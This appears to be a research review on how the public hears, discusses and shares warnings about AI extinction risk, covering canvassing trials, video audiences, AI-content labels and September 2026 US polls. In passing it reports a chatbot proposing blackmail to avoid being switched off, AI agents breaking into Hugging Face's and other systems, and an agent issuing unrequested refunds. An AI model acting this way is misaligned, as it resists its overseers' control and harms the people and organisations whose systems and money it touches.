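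Telling people how many others worry about AI might make them more willing to speak up, but only if they currently underestimate that number, which they may well do. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 US adult citizens, 47% said they felt concerned about advances in AI and 54% said they felt cautious (respondents could choose both). A woman who thinks only one in five of her colleagues is concerned might speak up if she learned that the true figure is nearer half.

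If someone keeps quiet about her worry that AI will cause extinction, correcting her guess about how many colleagues share it would help less than it would for a more general concern about AI. If she guesses that a quarter of them think AI is likely to cause extinction, Jain's poll suggests she is about right, and the true figure might confirm her decision to keep quiet. Campaigners would do better to tell people how many others are concerned about AI than how many think it is likely to cause extinction, unless they first find that people underestimate the second figure too.

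People may be more afraid of seeming ignorant or odd when they talk about AI than when they talk about climate change. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a PauseAI guide for campaigners, argues that people avoid the subject because it is technical and because others may laugh at them. The guide is advocacy rather than research, but its claim about embarrassment matches one PauseAI volunteer's experience. Nathan Metzger, an introvert with severe social anxiety, felt physically ill at the thought of approaching strangers with flyers. After about an hour, he felt that he knew what he was doing and began to enjoy it.

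Other people see no point in talking. One man in the New York interviews said asking whether AI should be developed was like asking whether he wanted the grass to be pink. He thought rogue developers would build it even if 99% of people objected. A few others were worried but opposed treaties or politicians who promised limits, because they didn't trust other countries or any politician. More evidence of danger probably wouldn't bring these people into the conversation, because they doubt that limits would work.

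Some people are just bored with the subject. In a poll of 2,000 US adults by Talker Research (2026), 54% said they were tired of hearing about AI. Someone who sighs when AI risk comes up may have no opinion about extinction.

It is less certain that getting people to talk would help. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication* cites research by Geiger, Swim and John Fraser in which people who discussed climate change more also felt more able to do something about it. Talking may have made them feel that way, or people who already felt that way may have talked more. Matthew Goldberg and his colleagues partly addressed this in 2019 by surveying more than 1,200 Americans twice. People who talked about global warming with family and friends were more likely to learn that scientists agree about it, and those who learned this tended to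 discuss it more later. AI experts disagree about extinction far more than climate scientists disagree about warming, so conversations about AI might just as easily spread doubt.

### What doorstep experiments have found

The best evidence on changing minds in conversation comes from trials about prejudice. In an early study, published in Science in 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green claimed that a single doorstep conversation could change people's views on same-sex marriage for months. Science retracted the paper after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were planning a similar study, found irregularities in the data.

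Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami, published in 2016. Canvassers talked to 501 voters for about ten minutes each, randomly assigning them to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences. Three months later, these voters were still less prejudiced against transgender people than the recycling group.

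Kalla and Broockman later ran three trials with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, published in 2020. In the first, some canvassers gave only arguments for including unauthorised immigrants. Others gave the same arguments, exchanged personal stories with the voter and avoided judging what the voter said. The arguments alone had no effect. The conversations with stories changed attitudes for at least four months, but only by 0.08 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 53% of the people who had such a conversation would score above the average person who hadn't.

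In 2025, Erik Santoro and his colleagues tested whether listening changes minds, as many canvassers believe, in a study of about 1,500 people on the subject of unauthorised immigrants. Hearing a story changed people's attitudes for at least five weeks. Listening to them attentively didn't make the story more persuasive, but it did make them think better of the person they were talking to, so it may still keep a conversation going.

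Ordinary campaigning has even less effect. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Effects were easier to find in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. Bores was running in a primary, which is one reason not to expect other campaigners to have even the effects Smith estimated.

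Nobody appears to have run a trial of this kind on AI risk, and the method may not transfer well. Almost everyone has felt judged, but nobody has experienced extinction, and the closest personal experience might be relying on a machine or an institution that failed. Prejudice is also partly a feeling about a group of people, which a story about one of them can change. A listener can be moved by a story about AI and still reasonably think it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

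### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Dana's brother has been reading about the Hugging Face break-in and wants to talk to her about it. If he begins by saying that AI could kill everyone, she may laugh or reach for her phone. PauseAI warns its volunteers that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. Instead, he asks whether AI has come up at the dental practice. Dana says that her manager is trying out software that answers the phone, and that she herself has started looking at job adverts.

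Dana might stop listening if he tells her that jobs matter little compared with extinction. PauseAI advises volunteers to acknowledge a worry like hers and build on it, and the woman with the newspaper is an example of how correcting someone can go wrong. But no experiment has compared the two approaches on AI, and one person who spent about a year at PauseAI came to doubt that people who join over other worries will eventually share its concern about extinction.

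He then tells her that his own employer gave an AI agent access to customers' accounts, and the agent refunded several people who hadn't asked for money. This is why the break-in bothered him. The doorstep trials suggest that a story like this works better than a list of arguments, especially if Dana tells one too.

Dana says it sounds like a film. She is pushing back, but she is still interested. He can agree that it does, then explain that the agents really did break into another company's systems. Research on two-sided messages supports answering the objection instead of ignoring it. One reader of the Manhattan volunteer's account suggested a cleverer answer, that Skynet seemed far-fetched because nobody would put a program they didn't understand in charge of nuclear weapons, yet people now give important tasks to such programs. This answer might work, but nobody has tested it, and Dana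 may feel that he has rehearsed it.

Dana then says that somebody will build it anyway. This is more likely to end the conversation than the remark about films, because it gives her a reason to stop thinking about the subject. If Witte's model is right, a more frightening story would be the wrong reply, since she already feels there is nothing she can do. He would do better to suggest one specific step, such as asking her state representative to support a bill that makes companies report incidents. He could add that nearly half of Americans are concerned about AI, but the climate studies suggest this would help only a little.

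If Dana tells her brother she is sick of hearing about AI, he should probably talk about something else. Pressing her could provoke reactance, and unlike a canvasser, he will see her again next week. If she says he has a point, he shouldn't make too much of it, because she may just be being polite, as people also are with canvassers. It would be a better sign if she brought the subject up herself a month later.

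## Who watches and shares AI risk content

Nobody appears to have measured how often people share messages about AI extinction risk, or how willing they are to share them. A few studies cover sharing news about AI's other effects, mostly on the economy. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from audience figures for online videos, research on why people share other content, and experiments that label text as AI-made. Studies of AI warnings tend to leave sharing out. For example, Noah Wilson had 100 Americans read short texts about catastrophic risk and asked how the reading affected their concern and their support for regulation, but not whether they would share the texts.

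### Willingness to share news about AI

The closest study concerns a present harm, the economic effects of AI. *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing* (Morganelli, 2022) summarises research by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd that compared stories about a particular case with stories about effects on society as a whole. The society-wide stories made people feel that the effects were relevant to them personally. People who felt this were more concerned, and concerned people were more willing to share the story.

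*Communicating Proximity*, Kirkpatrick's doctoral dissertation, reports the same pattern. It surprised him because the theory he was testing says that people picture nearby things concretely and distant things abstractly, so a particular case should have felt closer. The result also fits poorly with the advice to build a warning around one victim, as in the story about the nerve agent. Perhaps a reader can feel sorry for one laid-off worker and still think of the problem as someone else's, whereas a story about the whole job market includes the reader.

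The study is weaker evidence about sharing than it appears because the researchers controlled only which story people read, not who became concerned. People who already worried about AI may share more news about it. An indirect effect of this kind can also appear statistically when the two groups are about equally willing to share.

Worry may not drive most sharing about AI. *Who shares about AI?* (Kirkpatrick, Boyd and Hmielowski, 2025) surveyed 567 US citizens in November 2020. People who saw more about AI in the media tended to feel closer to its effects and to expect it to perform well, and people with those expectations shared more about it online. If that still holds, a warning has to spread partly through people who like the technology. But the survey was done two years before ChatGPT's release, when people who followed AI news were a much more unusual group.

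### The audience for two films

AI warnings reach some of their largest audiences through online video. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first film dramatises AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors. In the scenario, AI agents take over jobs and then AI research itself, until people must choose between slowing down and racing ahead. The charity's *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) recommends taking the scenario seriously without necessarily accepting all of it. The second film is about what happened when Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. The table gives the charity's own figures up to December 2025.

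| | AI 2027 film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,000 | 156,000 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| Views arriving from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | About $0.11 | About $0.40 |

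The AI 2027 film drew 1.4 million hours of viewing across 8.9 million views, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view. At a cost of $160,000, that is 525 minutes of viewing per dollar. Viewing times vary widely, from a few seconds to the whole film.

The value of those minutes is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website. At the bottom of that range, the film cost about $34 per equivalent hour of reading. The charity admits it has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards, and that it wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do.

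Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety. Both have been involved in funding such videos. They estimated the minutes people watched, then multiplied them by ratings for how influential the audience was, how well the video conveyed its message and how much they agreed with that message. They estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar of YouTube or Super Bowl advertising, by their estimate, buys about eight minutes before any adjustment, excluding production costs.

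The ratings account for some of that gap. Abramovitch and Chen gave a rating of 12 to the audience of Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, so each minute his viewers watch counts twelve times before the other two ratings apply. Abramovitch chose the rating partly because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first. But about 46 of the 50 or so people he asked were at a San Francisco workspace called Mox or a local social evening, so their answers are weak evidence about the wider public. Mox has since claimed, while promoting a paid fellowship for video makers, that AI safety videos produce about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. This is still about fifteen times what advertising buys, though Mox made the claim to attract people to its programme.

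The underlying data are also poor. Where a channel hadn't supplied its own figures, Abramovitch and Chen generally assumed that people watched a third of each video. Miles replied that the pair had overstated his funding about threefold and left out the videos he made for another channel, and that correcting both errors would make him 12 to 15 times as cost-effective. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had spent $4.4 million, roughly a quarter more than Abramovitch and Chen first assumed. It had the most views of any channel they compared but ranked only eighth for minutes per dollar.

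The ranking also depends heavily on the measure used. When a reader ranked the same channels by views per dollar, a TikTok account came first. Views per dollar may be the better measure for someone who thinks the first minute of a warning matters far more than the thirtieth. Abramovitch disagrees, and asks when anyone last acted because of a video shorter than a minute.

Few creators publish anything about who their viewers are. Michaël Trazzi, who owns the TikTok account, reports that a third of his audience is American and 61% is over 35, which is older than one might expect on TikTok. Janet Oganah, who mostly posts about AI and work, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience is female. These figures don't show what viewers thought about AI before they watched.

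### Why a view is not a share

Creators can buy views. Trazzi noticed that some AI safety podcasts had suspiciously few likes for their size, and gives the example of 20,000 views with 50 likes, a ratio of 0.25%. The ratio for the AI 2027 film was about 4%. A low ratio suggests that the podcast paid YouTube to show the episode to people, many of whom didn't care for it. The cost per minute then mostly reflects the price of advertising.

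Most other viewers find a video through YouTube's recommendations, which depend on predictions about who will click and keep watching. A video can therefore reach millions of people without any of them mentioning it to a friend. Its makers can help it spread by changing its title and thumbnail. 80,000 Hours tested both repeatedly and considers this crucial to its success. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to stay switched on. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the research paper, and that it then reached 10 million views.

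The new title made more people curious without improving the argument. A view counts the same whether it comes from a frightened parent or from someone who enjoys stories about killer robots.

Some campaigns instead reach people through creators who already have an audience. ControlAI, which lobbies British parliamentarians, drew only about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator reached 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. SciShow's Hank Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers presumably came for SciShow, so the 1.8 million views are evidence of the programme's popularity but little evidence of demand for ControlAI's message.

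The closest thing to a measure of sharing is the percentage of views that came from outside YouTube. For the AI 2027 film, this was 4% of 8.9 million views, or about 356,000, compared with about 30,000 for the MechaHitler film. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that people shared the AI 2027 film more in group chats and on social media. That's plausible, but the outside views probably also include readers of the charity's own newsletter, which went to 500,000 people. They also don't include links that were shared but never opened.

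### Why people pass things on

Research on what people share can suggest how AI warnings might spread. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) studied nearly 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. An article's odds of making the list were 34% higher if it evoked one standard deviation more anger than average, 30% higher for the same difference in awe and 21% higher for anxiety. Articles that evoked more sadness were less likely to make the list. About 20% of articles made it, so a 34% increase in the odds would raise an article's chance from 20% to roughly 25%.

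Anxiety should therefore help an extinction message spread, but only modestly. Practical usefulness raised the odds by 30%, as much as awe did, but an extinction message gives readers little useful advice to pass on. An article about chatbots and teenagers is more useful, because a parent can forward it to other parents with advice about settings.

In other experiments, people shared news more when it was presented in a way that made it seem relevant to them or to people they knew. People also consider how sharing will make them look. In four experiments with 3,656 people, Sacha Altay and his colleagues found that sharing fake news damaged a source's reputation, and that most participants would want to be paid to share it, even when it suited their politics. They asked for more money when their reputation was at stake. People who already worry about sounding odd when they talk about AI risk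 may also worry about posting a video with a title like *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which comes from one of ControlAI's collaborations. They might send it privately, or add a joke.

Whether a headline is true can have little effect on people's willingness to share it. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans true and false headlines. People were 56 percentage points more likely to call a true headline accurate than a false one, but only 6 points more likely to say they would consider sharing it. One false headline claimed that police had arrested hundreds of migrants with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans thought it was accurate, yet 51% would have considered sharing it. Pennycook and Rand think many people don't have accuracy in mind when they decide what to share, and they found that reminding people to consider it improved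 their choices.

In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), participants rated false statements about COVID-19 as less accurate when they were written by AI than when they were written by humans, but were about equally willing to share both kinds.

Altay and other colleagues offer a different explanation, which fits extinction messages unusually well. They asked 904 people how accurate various news stories were, how interesting each would be if true, and how likely they were to share it. People were more willing to share stories they rated as more accurate or more interesting. They can therefore be willing to share a story they doubt if it is interesting enough, and few claims would be more interesting, if true, than that AI is about to end humanity. Someone who gives that claim a 2% chance could still share it sincerely. This is the clearest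 prediction in the research that a warning could spread widely among people who don't believe it.

A study by Stefan Leach and colleagues, reported by PsyPost, suggests that messages can also spread without leading to action. It covered 24,785 petitions on Change.org and the posts on X that linked to them. Moral outrage helped petitions spread, but it didn't always get people to sign them. This may differ from the British petition trial, in which anger was the only emotion that predicted action, because the British researchers measured how people felt, while Leach's team measured the language of posts. An indignant post may attract people who want to express their own indignation, which they can do by reposting it without filling in a form.

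However, the prediction that alarm spreads may not hold. *When Fear Backfires* reports two studies of threatening messages in which emotional language reduced online sharing. It also finds that what people intended to share differed from what they did share. Perhaps readers treat emotional language as a sign that someone is trying to manipulate them. If so, people might share a frightening fact more when it is stated plainly. Berger and Milkman's articles had all passed through New York Times editors, who would have toned down overly emotional language.

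To test this on AI, researchers could give people real links to an extinction message or a present-harm message, then count how many links they pass on and how many their friends open. They could also ask the sharers what they believed and record who later signed something, to see how often sharing, believing and signing occur together.

### Labels on content made with AI

Campaigners increasingly use AI to help them write, and lawmakers in several countries want labels on AI-made content. Readers can use such a label to judge whether to trust a message, though it would be an odd label to see on a warning about AI. Nobody appears to have tested these labels on AI warnings, but several experiments have tested them on messages about other topics.

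In two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants, Altay and Gilardi (2024) labelled some headlines as AI-generated. The label lowered people's ratings of the headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether or not AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. People apparently assumed that AI had written the headlines without human review, so a label that mentions a human editor might have a smaller effect.

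In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered accuracy ratings by 0.16 on a five-point scale, as if about one reader in six had rated it one point lower. It slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy, by 0.10 on a four-point scale, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. The researchers didn't ask about sharing.

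The label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.08 among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since the experiment in mid-2024, because far more people now use chatbots. It could also have grown among people who have come to dislike AI.

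An American experiment from the same summer found even less of an effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 people a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. AI had written all the messages, and they raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about one point smaller with the AI label than with the human label. That difference could easily be chance, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about three points. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share didn't differ reliably either. Older people did respond less favourably to the AI label than to the human one,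 by about three points.

The three experiments' results are more consistent on persuasion than on sharing. Two measured support for a policy, and neither found that the label reduced it. Altay and Gilardi found that the label reduced sharing, but Gallegos and colleagues didn't. The amount of text may explain the difference, because people who see only a headline have little besides the label to judge it by, unlike those who have read a whole argument. The word "expert" may also have helped prevent a drop in sharing. Altay and Gilardi's result seems more relevant to social media, where people often share a headline without opening the article.

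In a message about AI risk, unlike one about student athletes, an AI label names the thing the message warns about. Readers might find a campaign hypocritical for using AI to warn about AI, or they might find the warning more striking for that reason. Without a label, AI writing doesn't seem to ruin a warning. ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and the headlines still made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe.

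People still guess whether content is AI-generated when it has no label. Some viewers of the AI in Context films decided that the presenter, Aric Floyd, must be AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. Floyd is a real person and a former actor.

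## How the public took the AI companies' own warnings in September 2026

In the first half of September 2026, Americans heard people inside AI companies warn about their own products. A researcher at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. News outlets also reported that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's in July.

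Five pollsters surveyed Americans between 13 and 28 September. Large majorities feared harm from AI, and most people with an opinion wanted companies to slow down or pause. But majorities had said much the same before the warnings. Most people also distrusted the company leaders who gave the warnings.

### Five polls in sixteen days

Public First, a London research firm, began its survey for Politico the day after Amodei's call. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the American results. YouGov surveyed people later that week for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos polled for Reuters, whose report appears in The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

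The other two surveys took place about a week later. One was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The other came from AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which recruits its panel at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the AP-NORC results, published on 8 October.

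| Pollster and dates | US adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| | | Pause AI development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | How fast AI should develop | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
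| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| | | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

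In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had been following coverage of the big AI companies' appeals for slower development and closer oversight, and 73% worried that the companies were doing too little to keep AI from seriously harming society.

### How the wording changes the totals

A writer could defend any figure from 17% to 73% for the share of Americans who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds up the Politico answers "moderate," "significant" and "almost certain" and gets 63% who see at least a moderate risk. Counting only the last two would give 37%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% could both choose "moderate."

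Quinnipiac's question was even easier to agree with. It asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, and 73% were. Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider remote, so all these figures could be true of the same public, even though only 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction from AI was likely.

The questions about pace differ even more. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, Politico's respondents had to choose between saying that AI is good enough now, so its development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue because of the significant benefits. Neither answer fits someone who wants better AI for medicine but also a pause for safety tests, or someone who wants companies to continue at half the speed.

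Quinnipiac offered four options, and the most popular was slowing down, at 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop, for a total of 77%, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports as nearly eight in ten in favour of slowing or stopping. Many of those who chose slowing down would presumably have split between pausing and continuing in the Politico poll, so the gap between 48% and 77% is mostly due to whether people could choose a middle course.

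Counting respondents who gave no opinion also lowers the percentage in favor. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good, and about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Among those who took a side, 81% were in favor. The same calculation for Politico's question gives 61% for a pause.

AP-NORC didn't ask what anyone should do. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose a law to slow it, for example because they don't trust the government to write one.

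### Whether the warnings changed minds

To show that the warnings changed opinion, pollsters would at least need answers to the same questions from before September, but they have published very few. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since it began asking in March. A three-point change between two samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

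In September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 34% expected more good. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from March. This is the best evidence against a sudden change in public opinion, but the question is only about daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make daily life worse.

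One of Quinnipiac's answers did change by more than chance would easily explain. The share who would oppose a data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72%. The warnings probably contributed little to this rise. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that in March, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason for opposing a data centre and 64% cited water use.

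Older polls with different questions show that most Americans already wanted caution:

| Poll | Finding before the warnings |
|---|---|
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development |
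| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | 71% said AI was moving too fast |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | 72% supported pausing or slowing development |

The question in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) made caution easy to choose, since the alternative was to develop AI quickly and accept mistakes. The Future of Life Institute (2025) is a campaign group with an interest in the result. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) gave people a reason for slowing down, which was to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Even so, five pollsters with different interests and questions all found large majorities favoring caution.

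These figures are not good evidence of a trend. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a May poll in which 71% said AI was moving too fast, while AP-NORC's figure after the warnings was 64%. Differences in the samples or the wording are a much more likely explanation for the lower figure than the warnings having reassured people. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about AI, and in September 73% were concerned about human survival, but these are different questions, so the figures don't show that concern fell.

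Public opinion of AI had also been worsening already. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. Concern might therefore have risen between spring and autumn without any warning from Amodei.

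YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed, because people were hearing about the break-ins at the same time.

The warnings may have had effects that these questions couldn't detect. Someone who already wanted a slowdown in August might now want it more strongly or choose a candidate because of it. Repeating Jain's question about voters' top two issues would therefore be more informative than another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

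### Why people distrust the leaders but share their fear

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% both distrusted the leaders and shared some of the fear they had voiced.

These views are compatible. Residents who think the owners of a chemical plant are careless can still believe the manager when he admits that a tank might leak, and they'll be more frightened than if they trusted the owners. Distrust may also cause some of the fear, because a dangerous technology is more worrying in the hands of people who seem reckless or greedy.

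Quinnipiac found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so, which was the fear in the headlines. The humans who might use AI for harm could include the AI companies' leaders.

People could interpret a company leader's warning in several ways, and their reaction would depend on the interpretation. They could see it as an admission against interest, a statement that is more believable because it hurts the speaker. The Anthropic researcher gave up his job, and Amodei promised to slow development of his company's most advanced models. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen seems to have taken the warnings this way. She told the European Parliament that if the people who develop the technology are clear, Europe should be clear too.

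Some of the public may agree with her. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), an article about the Politico poll, reports that people consider the researchers' warnings genuine. That trust may not extend to executives, since an executive who stays at a company has more to gain than an employee who resigns. In the July focus groups, warnings from company leaders didn't move conservatives.

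Critics such as Marcus suspect the warnings are marketing. The closest evidence on whether the public agrees is CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May survey of 2,064 adults. Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science or make everyday tasks easier. The survey didn't ask about warnings, but people who suspect a company's motives for promoting AI could well suspect its motives for warning about it.

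Lazar and colleagues raised another suspicion in 2023, that the companies want rules that suit them. The polls don't show how many people share it, but they show that few want to leave safety to the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting standards. The agreement that Donald Trump announced with the companies on 29 September was voluntary and let them police themselves. All five polls had finished by then, so none measured the reaction to it.

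Company leaders may also want rules that bind their competitors because none of them dares to slow down alone. Stepan Gershuni, a venture capitalist, told The Insider that Musk, Amodei and Altman understand the technical risks but fear losing to competitors and being held responsible for a disaster. If he is right, their calls for a slowdown are both sincere and self-interested.

The incidents could explain the fear even if people don't trust company leaders, and the attack on Hugging Face did make an impression on the August focus groups. But if the break-ins were the main cause, one might expect more than a third of Quinnipiac's respondents to worry most about autonomous agents.

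The earlier polls suggest a simpler explanation for much of the apparent contradiction. Most Americans had wanted AI companies to be more careful since at least 2025, so in September the companies' leaders were endorsing an opinion the public had reached on its own. People can welcome the endorsement without trusting the leaders any more than before.

### People who want development to continue

Opposition to a slowdown ranges from 13% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, who said it would be a bad thing, to 31% in the Politico poll, who chose continued development. Only 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, so most opponents seem content with the current pace.

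Not everyone who accepts the speed of AI development dismisses the dangers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, who thinks AI could make people lazy and weaken personal connections. But she expects any technology to speed up once it gets going, so she says "the speed doesn't really bother me".

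Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, is more worried but sounds no more likely to act. His main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This is the low efficacy that Witte warns about in her model.

The main political argument against slowing AI development, which Trump also makes, is that China would gain an advantage. How many people accept it depends on whether they have to weigh it against safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed staying ahead of China was important, but 81% said safety should come before innovation. Slightly fewer than half of AP-NORC's respondents called competing with China an extremely or very important goal for government AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

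When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The result was similar nine months earlier, before the warnings. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that two in ten voters preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

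These questions may still understate the force of the argument about competing with China, because they describe one option as safe, responsible or careful, and few people want to choose the opposite. They also don't ask what people would do if China refused to slow down. The CBS poll found that Americans who wanted to slow AI also saw a need to compete with China, so a politician could appeal to either view. In an April Fox News poll, competitiveness was also the only subject on which more voters thought AI helped the country than hurt it, by 38% to 32%.

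Some people reject the argument outright. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare lessons, told the Associated Press she couldn't see why China's actions should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats differ less over how dangerous AI is than over what to do about it. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, emphasises this agreement. However, more Harris voters (72%) than Trump voters (61%) saw at least a moderate risk.

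The gap is wider on policy. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Nearly half of Trump voters also said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks (Irtafax, 2026). When AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast.

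Some of this may be loyalty to Trump, who had publicly rejected a slowdown, rather than a different judgement about AI. But his influence had limits. Steve Bannon, one of his close allies, called for federal action on AI, as did the progressive senator Bernie Sanders. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI.

Neither party has gained much from the public's concern. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would do better. In 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 65-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether Harris would handle AI regulation better than Trump, which was the smallest gap on any issue it tested.

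People who voted for neither candidate get little attention in these reports. In the Politico poll, 22% of all adults didn't know whether they wanted a pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. The other respondents, many of whom presumably hadn't voted, must have been much less sure.

### The United States and other countries

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. In each of the six countries, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 31% to 40%.

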